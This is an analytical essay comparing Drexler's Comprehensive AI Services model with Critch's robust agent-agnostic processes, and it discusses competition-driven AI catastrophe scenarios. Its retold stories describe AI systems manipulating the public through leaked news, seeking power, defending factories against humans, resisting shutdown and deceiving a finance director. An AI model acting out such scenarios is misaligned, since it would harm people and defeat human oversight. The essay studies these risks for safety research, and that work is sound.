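# Robust agent-agnostic processes and AI services: can competition cause catastrophe without misaligned agents?

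## Agents, services, and what Drexler's report claims

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general capability comes from many systems that each do a limited task, rather than from one machine with its own aims. Drexler (2019) set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was responding to a view of AI risk best known from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) improves itself until it is more capable than its makers and then pursues its goals at their expense. Drexler argues, roughly, that people can have everything useful that such a machine would provide without building one.

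Two years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch attributed the danger to what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His main example was competitive pressure to produce, which he thought could end in human extinction. Avoiding goal-directed machines is an obvious remedy for the danger Bostrom described, but a much less obvious one for the danger Critch described.

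### One job done two ways

A company that wants AI to run its purchasing could install a goal-directed agent, which is a system that chooses its actions over an open-ended period to bring about some state of the world. The agent's goal might be to keep the cost of materials as low as possible for as long as the company exists. It would forecast demand, find suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders, but its goal does not limit it to those activities. Lobbying against a tariff would also lower costs, and misleading the finance director about a risky contract might too. A shutdown would end the agent's influence on prices, so it will tend to choose plans in which it keeps running.

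The company could instead use AI services. An AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a given task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts this with an agentic AGI, which carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. In the purchasing department, one service takes the sales records and returns a table of forecast quantities for the next quarter. Another uses the table to produce a shortlist of suppliers, with prices and delivery risks. A manager picks a supplier, and a negotiating service bargains with it until Friday, under a price ceiling. Each service stops once it has delivered its result. If the company wants a better forecaster, it uses a development service to train a new one, rather than having the old forecaster rebuild itself.

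A service can be intelligent and knowledgeable. Drexler's usual example is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still have no objective beyond translating the passage it is given. Services can also act in the world, as the negotiator does, and Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents such as self-driving cars among them. The two designs differ in the scope and duration of what the system is optimised for. He concedes that there is "no bright line" here. For example, an instruction to keep the factory supplied, with no budget and no end date, falls somewhere between the two.

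The bounds matter because of Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument, which holds that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals: to survive, to keep their goals unaltered, to become more intelligent, to improve their technology and to acquire resources. Drexler accepts the argument but points out that it applies only when the final goals concern the indefinite future. A system conducting a negotiation that ends on Friday would waste effort by gathering resources for next year. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what its goals can be, so very high intelligence can be applied to small, finite goals.

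On this view, better optimisation keeps components more tightly bounded. The harder developers optimise a component for speed and quality at its task, the less computation it spends on anything else, and such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That seems right, but optimisation protects only what the performance measure includes. If the company scores its negotiating service on price alone, stronger optimisation also removes any consideration of how the supplier treats its workers.

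### Growth without a self-improving machine

In the older picture the engine of progress sits inside the agent, which redesigns itself, becomes better at redesigning and repeats. Drexler moves the engine outside. His argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
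3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up AI research and development, including the work that produces the next advances.

Drexler presented the first step as an assumption, and said that taking advanced AI seriously means making it. As evidence that the process had begun, he pointed to work from 2017 in which machine-learning systems searched for better network architectures and training algorithms. He expected people to keep defining the search spaces for some time.

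AI research is also a collection of loosely related tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips. These tasks require different skills, and none requires universal competence. Better tools can therefore produce better tools across the field without any single tool rewriting itself. This improvement is still recursive, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to its pace.

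Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A pool of services that includes developing new services has that ability, even if no single service does. He intends "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to match "general" in AGI, so the model by definition covers whatever an AGI could do for people. Comprehensive services therefore also include building dangerous agents. Agents are one product that a customer might order, though he thinks the practical reasons for ordering self-modifying ones are weak.

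Competition sometimes helps Drexler's case. A developer that pools the experience of *N* self-driving cars gathers a given amount in 1/*N* of the time, and the training cost per car falls in the same proportion. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not keep up. Competition therefore pushes developers to separate the learning system from the product. A product that does not learn on the road stays fixed, so developers can test it before release.

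One section of Drexler's report argues that a pool of services, however large, need not amount to an agent. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a chooser whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will act to maximise the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Drexler argues that these conditions are easy to meet and imply little, since a system that does nothing meets them, as does one that acts only once. A group of rational agents, moreover, need not maximise any utility function. Game theory shows that their interaction need not even reach Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

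Drexler finds this result reassuring, since a pool of rival services does not act as a single agent and a client can use one service to criticise another's proposals. But if interacting parties can miss Pareto optimality, they can also end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative, so the absence of a hidden agent does not guarantee a good outcome.

### Description and recommendation

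Section 4 of Drexler's report separates description from recommendation. Drexler describes the AI of the time as advancing through partly automated research and reaching users as services that translated, recognised faces, steered cars and beat Go masters. He projects that this pattern will extend, without a technological break, to superhuman services for nearly every task. He recommends keeping to this pattern deliberately, and expects developers to accept guidelines to that effect more readily because the guidelines would not slow competitive development.

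These parts of the case need different tests. When firms build open-ended agents, that is evidence against the projection but not against the recommendation, which may become more urgent. The recommendation is weaker if developers must give up a lot to keep to services, because the small sacrifice involved was supposed to persuade them. Drexler often writes that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents, which combines two claims. "Readily could" is about engineering, but "will" is about what competing developers choose to do, which an engineering argument cannot settle.

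Drexler thinks so many people want to build AGI agents that someone probably will, unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that the world will already have superintelligent advice and security services by then.

### Aligned with whom, and among how many

If the purchasing services work exactly as the manager intends, they have single-single alignment (also called one-to-one alignment or intent alignment), which means that one AI system does what its one user or owner wants. The definition doesn't cover anyone else, such as a supplier's employees or the people who live downstream of its factory.

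Drexler does propose wider-reaching models, trained on news, history, fiction, law and advice columns to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. A purchasing service that used such a model could warn the manager that outsiders would object to a contract. But someone still has to install the model and accept a more expensive contract instead, and a manager whose rival charges less has a reason not to.

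The number of such managers, and how evenly matched they are, is a separate question. A future is unipolar if one actor holds advanced AI and dominates the rest, and multipolar if several actors hold it and none dominates. Bostrom's runaway agent belongs to a unipolar future, while competition between producers requires several actors.

CAIS is compatible with a world of one dominant power or several. Drexler expects the world's total AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system, which makes it less likely that one machine would take over. But he writes that if progress accelerates steeply and relies on proprietary tools, wide gaps could open between competing groups and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leading organisation.

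### The risks on Drexler's list

Drexler describes several risks in section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Developers could use advanced services to build autonomous, self-modifying agents, which could threaten humanity's existence if nobody directs or constrains them properly. Because the services are neutral between uses, they would also help bad actors, though other services could help to detect these people and defend against them. He also warns, more tentatively, that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

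Two other entries on Drexler's list require neither malicious people nor rogue AI. The first is disruptive applications, where "one person's service may be another person's threat", whether to a business model, a job, privacy or military security. Both sides may have legitimate interests, so the remedy is a matter for politics, law and economics. The second is seductive and addictive applications. AI already helps make games harder to stop playing and messages more appealing, whether or not they are true, and Drexler sees enormous scope for systems that "please the people they harm". He calls the questions this raises potentially intractable. In both cases every system may be doing what its owner asked, and with seductive products the user is happy too, so single-single alignment offers no protection.

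Drexler also expects ordinary harms such as failures, abuse and economic disruption to come sooner than people think, perhaps in more acute forms. He judges the extreme risks relatively avoidable. In his preface he says that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do looks fairly tractable, which leaves the question of how people will choose to use them.

### How far he deals with competition

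Section 14 has no separate entry for harm from competition as such. Drexler discusses competition elsewhere, mostly as a pressure on particular decisions. He argues, for instance, that rivalry gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. He also argues that a race to develop AI faster need not push people out of basic research, because they can set objectives and monitor results from outside the research loop without slowing it down. He explicitly excludes applications that act on the world from that discussion. Yet applications are what producers sell, and selling them puts producers under pressure to cut whatever their customers do not pay for.

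Drexler is gloomier about AI systems that give advice. If developers compete and measure success by demand for a system's output, the advice that sells best will often be harmful, just as the news that draws most attention is often false. He concludes that without effective counter-pressure, competition will often favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and he adds that it already does. He makes a similar point about design services, comparing them to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health, and says that effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems there. In both cases, competition can cause harm even if no system has a goal of its own.

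Section 19 comes closest to Critch's concern. Drexler finds Bostrom's convergent subgoals in the wider economy, where no agent plans them. Software stays in use by being useful, systems acquire resources by selling services (or by theft and fraud), and competition drives technology forward. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light. He writes that the combined effect of AI-enabled processes in society would tend to advance the same subgoals even if no AI agent of Bostrom's kind existed. He aims to show that such tendencies do not add up to a will, and he is persuasive. But tendencies can do damage without a will, and he does not ask in that passage how much damage a tropism could do.

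If every firm in an industry ran its purchasing, design and sales on bounded services that did what its managers wanted, no machine would have a goal that outlasted its task. Each firm would still have to match its rivals' costs or lose its customers, and the services would make every firm quicker at doing so. If the danger comes from how automated producers interact, does it matter whether any of them has goals?

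## What a robust agent-agnostic process is

The term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch posted on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. In each of the post's stories, humanity dies out as a result of AI, and Critch blames RAAPs rather than any single person, company or machine.

### A walk to a restaurant

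His first example is a harmless one, a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them and she wanders off, the others keep going and she takes steps to rejoin them. The people at the front take more responsibility for the route, while those at the back mostly follow. The process is agent-agnostic because these roles persist even though different people may fill them at different times.

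Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade her not to join them. Similarly, Critch thinks that if a process is leading towards human extinction, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop it, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

He suspects that a robust process has a control loop behind it, feedback that returns the process to its course after a disturbance. In the economy, the loop he has in mind is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose ten equal-sized parcel firms each let software make 60 per cent of their decisions. The owner of one firm dislikes this and hands every decision back to people, so the industry average falls to 54 per cent. If her firm is now slower and more expensive, her customers move to the other nine, and once they have all left,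 the average is back at 60 per cent. If people decide as quickly and cheaply as the software does, the customers stay and the average remains at 54 per cent. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much slower and more expensive human decisions are.

The walkers and the parcel firms return to their course for different reasons. The walk recovers because the straggler wants her dinner. The parcel industry recovers even if no firm wants more automation, as long as customers prefer cheaper parcels. This matters for Drexler's proposal because replacing the participants with bounded services should weaken a loop that runs through their own goals, but might not weaken one that runs through customers' choices.

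"Agent-agnostic" is also a weaker description than it may seem. It means that the outcome doesn't depend much on which agents take part, but the process still needs agents. If everyone on the walk had already eaten, the group would probably not go to the restaurant. The outcome can stay the same when one hungry person replaces another, or when one firm that needs customers replaces another, and still depend heavily on the people being hungry or the firms needing customers. So anyone who calls a process agent-agnostic should say which agents could be replaced, and by whom, without changing the outcome much.

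### Roles and structure

Critch locates the cause in the structure of the interaction. He therefore treats avoiding dangerous RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with choosing rules so that people who follow their own interests produce a desired result. He also borrows from sociology the idea of a "field", a social arena in which surrounding processes explain people's behavior better than freedom or chance does. He summarizes the relationship as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs".

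Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, explained it in a comment under the name tkgilbert. He wrote that the term covers settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To understand how a market might end in disaster, he would ask whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether regulators are likely to end up serving the industry, and whether unions exist. He would expect to learn less from studying what one firm may or may not do. Gilbert thinks particular kinds of market failure are the most likely route to a multipolar disaster, and that governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

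Gilbert's version is easier to apply than the general definition because it compares two explanations. If a researcher can predict what an industry will do from its structure, and knowing which firms are in it barely improves the prediction, the process is agent-agnostic to that extent. On this test, agent-agnosticism should be weaker where a few firms dominate. In an industry of three companies, one chief executive who changes her mind alters what a third of the industry does, and her rivals may not have the capacity to take over her customers.

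Critch chose not to call RAAPs agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who want to, he informally defines a RAAP running on a set of "host" agents as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with it at the level of one host. He doesn't recommend reading his stories that way. Drexler was similarly careful about his tropisms, tendencies of an economy that resemble an agent's subgoals.

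He was less sure about the word "robust", and wondered whether "resilient" would be better. One commenter thought so, arguing that in everyday language a robust thing is hard to change, while a resilient thing recovers after a change, so the outcome is robust because the process is resilient. The security writer Schneier quotes an interview in which Sander van der Leeuw makes much the same distinction. In van der Leeuw's terms, a robust system withstands pressure without really changing its behaviour, and a resilient one absorbs some changes and keeps going. The parcel industry is resilient in this sense. The choice of word also affects how people try to stop the process, because they will look for a harder push if they think it is robust and for whatever restores it if they think it is resilient.

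### The Production Web

The main story in the post is the Production Web. Critch tells it in several versions, and version 1a goes as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions.
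2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them, and can even settle some conflicts. Companies in nearly every industry automate management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Those that automate less begin to fall behind.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster and more inventively. In materials, property, construction and utilities they trade more and more with one another. New "precision manufacturing" companies use robots to build almost anything. Together these companies form a web that can operate with no input from companies outside it.
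4. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies. The workers receive very generous retirement packages.
5. Banks run by humans are now too slow, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Governments lose the paper trail, and audits tell them little.
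6. The companies sell a great wealth of goods to people at very low prices. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
7. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for their basic needs.
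8. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch describes each company's objective loosely as "maximizing production" within its sector. He adds that the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that companies tuned for productive business practices when the software was new. Several commenters took this to mean that the systems are simply misaligned with their owners.

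Competition easily explains why firms would automate management, why automated firms would prefer fast partners and why they would abandon slow banks. It explains the last two steps much less well, because a firm that spent money defending its factories against its own customers would have higher costs than a rival that did not. Critch may think that firms with unprotected factories would not last, but he doesn't tell the story at that level of detail.

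### The same story with a different cast

Critch then retells the story with changes in who does what and when. The table sets his later versions beside version 1a.

| Version | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1b, engineering first | Coding assistants take over engineers' jobs, and software for managing comes later. | Firms that automate less fall behind. The companies leave banks and regulators behind as in 1a, and the ending is the same. |
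| 1c, banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. | Management software comes first. Governments still can't shut the web down, and the ending is the same. |
| 1d, a "flash economy" | Organisations run by software, trading in a new digital currency, do in one or two years what takes much longer in 1a. | The objectives are opaque and favour production. People benefit until it is too late to stop, and the ending is the same. |

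In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down and return to production centred on humans. The governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. By then, competition between countries has already weakened regulation, because a country that regulates too much loses firms. The same kind of loop operates among firms, which lose customers if they automate too little.

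Critch thinks the outcome doesn't depend on whether automated banks replace human ones or human banks automate themselves, as long as somebody eventually automates the management of money. It also doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. He thinks control loops are useful to look for because a person who finds one can predict that machines will tend to replace people without knowing which machines will do so or in what order.

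In version 1d, a company called CoinMart releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make and carry out deals through programs called smart contracts. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. One DAO buys controlling shares in property companies and, by the end of the first year, is building 100,000 free houses a day. Homeowners also get free cars and yachts, which discourages them from supporting regulation. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. The three DAOs divide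 the planet and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting.

The DAOs are very different from Drexler's bounded services. They seek computing power to improve their bargaining, run their own AI research and head off opposition, much as Bostrom expects of a goal-directed agent. Critch thinks competition makes factories of this kind more likely, because it selects for agents that produce quickly. He also says a single dominant agent could build them. Version 1d has more goal-directed agents than any other version, so it is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

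### The Flash War

Critch's other main example is a war. Two countries each develop AI to monitor foreign weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of autonomous drones, and each hopes this will deter the other from attacking.

With humans out of the loop, each country sets its system to automatically retaliate by completely destroying the enemy and its allies if the system detects an attack. One day a system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. With humans in the loop, each country appoints people to watch the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate in the same way if they see an attack. When a system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, the resulting war also kills everyone.

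Critch thinks the process both wars share is the deterrence of major threats with major threats. Both wars could be called accidents, and he agrees that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. A false alarm is deadly only because each side has promised annihilation in response to an alarm, so a way to de-escalate would also remove some of the danger, even with the same faulty detector. He adds that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace but doesn't guarantee safety, because two sides could keep reluctantly building killer robots until nobody was left.

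The Flash War illustrates agent-agnosticism more clearly than the Production Web does, because its two versions differ in little except whether a person or a machine decides to retaliate. But it assumes that the people in the second version do what their instructions require. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and did not treat it as a real attack. A machine set to retaliate automatically would have acted on the warning. Public instructions make refusal less likely, and may be enough to make the two versions end the same way most of the time, but the exceptions matter a good deal when one of the possible outcomes is extinction.

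### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch says that if one of the Production Web stories came true, there would be two ways to explain it. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world and then from existing.

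Critch regards the two views as compatible, like chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, but they point to different remedies. On the agent-focused view, the natural remedy is to make sure that all the agents have suitably strong preferences against pushing humans aside or killing them. On the agent-agnostic view, it is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. He concedes that researchers have yet to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in any given industry, or what would convince the parties that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

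The two remedies overlap because one of them requires fixing all the agents. Suppose the purchasing manager from the previous section installs the model of outsiders' objections and loses customers to rivals who don't. Her services now have better preferences, but they buy a shrinking share of the industry's materials. To fix the agents throughout the industry, somebody has to make every firm install such a model, including firms that don't exist yet. That requires a law or an agreement that changes the conditions of competition, which is the agent-agnostic remedy. A rule that only slowed competition would also be insufficient, since a system that wanted to harm people could still do so slowly.

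Critch also says that "not all RAAPs are bad". He endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in regulation, where organisations would compete to offer ways to regulate AI risks. He sees it as an attempt to start a robust process that protects society. Another of his examples is high-reliability organisations, the social scientists' term for institutions that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their routines keep working as staff come and go. The features that make a harmful process hard to stop could therefore also help a protective process last.

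### What the stories can establish

Swapping the agents in a story is a good way to explain the concept but a poor way to test it, because the author decides how each version ends. If Critch changes the order in which jobs disappear and humanity still dies out, he has shown that the idea is coherent, since one can describe different sequences with the same outcome, but not that a real economy would reach that outcome. To some extent, Critch relies on what his readers already believe. He suggests that if the stories are not too hard to imagine, it is probably because the market forces in them are not too unrealistic.

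Even if that is true of the market forces, the story could end differently, because competition might make firms automate without making them use up the oxygen. Some of the research Critch cites also makes the direction of the process less certain. In 2016 Armstrong and colleagues analysed a race in which companies abandon safety standards because those that keep them fall behind, and Critch counts this as a RAAP. But he notes that Hunt, in 2020, found historical precedent for races to the top and to the middle as well, and expected competition to work differently in different industries. If competition can raise standards in one industry and lower them in another, we can't predict the outcome just from knowing that firms compete.

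One commenter asked Critch for a post about a single RAAP, covering what causes it, what empirical evidence shows that it exists, and how it affects different accounts of the danger from AI. Such a study might take one industry and find cases in which a leading adopter of automation went bankrupt or abandoned it. If the rest of the industry soon resumed automating, that would be evidence of robustness. The researcher could then compare industries with strong and weak competition, because automation should resume more slowly where firms can survive without keeping prices low. The study would need to fix the outcome in advance, preferably with a date, because a prediction such as "somebody eventually automates this job" is too easy to satisfy.

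Simulation is another possibility. *System Level Safety Evaluations* (2025), which links to Critch's post, proposes using groups of AI agents to stress-test institutions, for example by checking whether a society under coordinated pressure from adversaries still ends up with accurate beliefs. But nobody in the first three versions of the Production Web is trying to undermine anything. To simulate those versions, researchers would have to set up ordinary competition, put different kinds of participant into the same roles and see whether humans lose control each time. They would also need evidence that real markets have rules similar to the ones they chose for the simulation.

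Adam Shimi, who admired the post and mentors people new to alignment research, objected more specifically in the comments that nearly all the stories assume a significant part of the economy can always make the most efficient change and always does. He pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a firm that automates. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

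Shimi's objection weakens the control loop but doesn't remove it. A parcel firm with large reserves might keep its human managers for a decade, and loyal customers might pay extra for them. Either would slow the industry's return to its previous level of automation and give governments time to act. The delay is a problem for Critch mainly if it is long compared with the rest of the story. He says he cares little about speed, and he may be right that the same process can run fast or slowly. But the people in his stories fail because they understand too late, so the result could easily depend on the loop's speed.

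### Earlier and later versions

Critch lists many earlier writers who imagined an economy that no longer serves the people who built it. The closest precedent is the "ascended economy", which the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described in 2016 as a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Turchin and Denkenberger later attributed such an economy to market forces rather than to an agent. In addition to what they described, Critch says he wants to draw attention to how the steps of the process are somewhat independent of who carries them out.

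Alexander described a more general version of the problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), where he asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. His answer, "Moloch", was rhetorical and named no particular agent. Critch's description of the Production Web reminded several of his colleagues of this essay. Critch's control loop is a more useful answer than a name because it gives an investigator something to look for.

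Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out a related idea, structural risk, in 2019. In Critch's account, a structural risk arises from the relationship between agents, such as two countries that distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. He finds their view fairly agent-agnostic, but says they pay little attention to the control loops that make such situations last. In the Flash War, someone who knows only that the two countries distrust each other might arrange a summit to improve relations, while someone who looks for the loop would also ask what would drive them apart again afterward.

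Critch and David Krueger had approached the same danger through unemployment in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020). One type of risk in ARCHES is a slippery slope from automation that puts people out of work to automation that leads to their extinction. The Production Web involves a broader mechanism, in which people lose control of banks, companies and governments as well as their jobs. Unemployment is one stage of it, and the retired workers are comfortable for a while.

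By 2021 Critch also thought research was badly divided, because technical researchers who worried about extinction mostly studied single systems, while many who studied groups of agents did not work on extinction. He hoped multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, would bring the two groups together, because its researchers already study alliances and the overuse of shared resources.

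In the discussion below the post, he gave a rough estimate of 10 per cent or more for the chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would each give up more and more control over their technology, and over the safety of its economic activity, until humans died out without choosing to. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both numbers were well below what he would have said three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes. These are personal estimates, and he showed no calculation for them. He has kept referring to the post since, for example in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, from October 2024.

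### Drexler's place in the idea

*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023) reprints a review of Critch's post that Shimi wrote when LessWrong users assessed the best posts of 2021. Shimi called it one of the most important posts ever written on how AI might end in disaster, because it shows that disaster doesn't require any agent to take over the whole world. "It is not about agency", he wrote. He added that the insight "was already present in Drexler's work", but that Drexler's account of CAIS was "completely unreadable and so no one cared".

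One commenter on the post accepted that the stories were a proof of concept for important problems unrelated to agency, but thought that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post distracted from them.

Shimi is right that no single agent takes over in the Production Web, but he goes too far when he says the problem appears in a purely structural setting where agency doesn't matter. Managers, companies and DAOs make choices at every step, and some of the DAOs scheme. The stories support a narrower claim, that replacing any one of these agents would make little difference. Neither the stories nor the reply itself is enough to settle the reply's claim about relative size.

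Shimi is partly right about Drexler. Drexler's tropisms don't need an agent to plan them, but he didn't describe a loop that would defeat attempts to change course.

Critch never tests Drexler's proposal by retelling his story with services throughout, which would mean giving every system a task that ends. In version 1a, the management assistant begins as something close to a service, because it recommends a decision and a manager decides. Then managers let it run their staff with no end date, and the rest of the story is about open-ended systems. If every system were a service, the early steps would probably still happen, since customers would still leave the slower firms. The last steps would be much harder to keep, because a service that stops when its contract ends doesn't defend a factory for years after people want to close it, unless somebody keeps renewing the contract.

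## How strongly competition favours producers that ignore human ends

A firm renews a service's contract if the service is good for business, so competition between firms affects which services last. Producers that reinvest more of their income, or reinvest it sooner, come to make up more of the economy, whether or not anyone intends this. Suppose two parcel firms start at the same size. One spends all its profit on new depots. The other spends nine tenths of its profit on new depots and the rest on reducing noise for people who live near them. The second firm's customers may be happy with it, but it opens fewer depots each year than the first, and eventually most parcels go through the first firm.

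How soon that happens depends on the oversight cost, *d*, which is the share of its growth that a producer gives up by keeping humans in its decisions or by serving human ends. If the first parcel firm grows at the same rate as the economy, the second has a *d* of 0.1. In general, a producer with oversight cost *d* grows at (1 − *d*) times the economy's rate. Once the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the producer has grown by *G*^(1 − *d*), and dividing that by *G* gives the change in its share:

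share afterwards = share before × *G*^(−*d*)

| Oversight cost *d* | Share left after the economy grows 100-fold | Growth of the economy that halves the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.2 | 40% | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4-fold |

A producer can lose most of its share of the economy and still get richer. With a *d* of 0.5, it grows tenfold while the economy grows a hundredfold. The smaller share becomes dangerous if larger producers can use their size to take what the smaller one needs, for example by outbidding it or going to war. Critch and his critics agree that competition selects for producers that invest heavily, but they disagree about the size of *d*.

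### The case that the cost is tiny

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion below Critch's post that achieving human values takes very few resources. He thought that selection against those values would have no real effect "before the end of time", as long as single-single alignment proves manageable.

In Christiano's example, the economy saves 99 per cent of its income on average and one saver saves only 95 per cent. He wrote that the saver's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. This overstates the loss, and the correct figure helps his case. If growth is proportional to savings, the saver's growth rate is 95/99 of the average, so *d* is about 0.04 and the share falls by about 31 per cent.

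Christiano also thinks that people need fairly little to stay safe and keep their present quality of life. A group that cared about people could pay for rapidly rising living standards out of a small fraction of what it owned at the start. A fixed cost like this reduces a producer's share much less than a constant *d* does. Suppose a producer spends a fifth of its initial annual returns on keeping people fed and safe, and goes on spending that amount every year while reinvesting the rest. At first it grows as slowly as a producer with a *d* of 0.2, but as its returns grow, the fixed spending takes up less of them and *d* shrinks towards zero. After hundredfold growth it has about 80 per cent of its original share, compared with 40 per cent if *d* had stayed at 0.2. Its share never falls below 80 per cent of the original, however long the growth continues.

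He added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Low-tax countries might gradually outcompete others, but he expected that to happen even more slowly.

Christiano also relied on Carl Shulman's argument about an extreme case, in which two civilisations race to colonise the universe. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other cares only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the first would be almost exactly as competitive as the second, because it can expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives after it has reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, its self-replicating probes only have to carry an instruction about what to do later. He suggests that the instruction might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind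 after a journey of ten billion light-years. Even that handicap would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space puts most galaxies in ours permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the gap grows large.

One reply to Shulman accepted most of this but said the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. A bigger problem for the comparison with firms is that the humane civilisation saves resources by postponing nearly everything it values, and people alive today can't postpone eating. Christiano's point about small, fixed costs answers the objection about food. But a probe can obey an instruction in its memory almost instantly, while a manager may take an afternoon to review a contract. Shulman's figure accounts for the resources a machine uses to carry a goal, but not for the time people spend checking how it pursues that goal.

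### Why the cost may be large early on

Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small burden in the long run, but he expected ignoring human values to be a larger advantage early on, while several powers were still competing to develop the technology.

The disadvantage of waiting for people supports his view. Suppose a firm's software takes nine days to prepare a deal and a manager takes one day to approve it. A rival with no manager completes ten deals while the firm completes nine, so if growth depends on the number of deals, *d* is 0.1. If better software prepares the deal in one day and the manager is no faster, *d* rises to 0.5. If the software needs only a tenth of a day, *d* is about 0.91. Feeding people takes a smaller share of the economy as it grows, but waiting for them puts a firm further behind as machines get faster, at least until firms drop the checks.

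Thin profit margins also magnify the effect of small expenses. If a firm earns 5 per cent on its sales and reinvests all of it, spending 1 per cent of sales on oversight cuts its growth by a fifth. A share lost early is not regained when the disadvantage ends. If a producer's *d* is 0.5 while the economy grows tenfold, and *d* is zero from then on, its share falls to 32 per cent of the original and stays there.

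Critch told a story about how such an advantage could build up without anyone stopping it. Cultures A and B both have transformative AI, and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ comes to favour efficient business practices over human values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate A′. A′ comes to dominate public discussion in A and makes A more productive than B, for example by developing fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B geopolitically, A's leaders have little power to suppress A′, and B responds by letting a similar subculture develop. Power passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control too. Throughout the story, the AI does what the members of A′ want.

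Critch argues that each advantage is too small to attract regulators, but that they add up. But under the formula, a small advantage needs a lot of economic growth to shift market share. With a *d* of 0.05, the economy must grow about a million-fold before a humane producer loses half its share, which takes roughly 470 years at 3 per cent a year, and 20 years even if the economy doubles every year. A larger advantage would shift share faster, but it would also be easier to notice.

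Copying could let a business practice spread much faster than the firms that invented it grow. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but still invest to have more influence later. Critch replied that for members of B, the easiest way to gain influence will often be to invest in organisations like those of A′, or to imitate them. But copying doesn't explain the original advantage. Christiano asked why A′ was better at acquiring influence in the first place, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to copy it.

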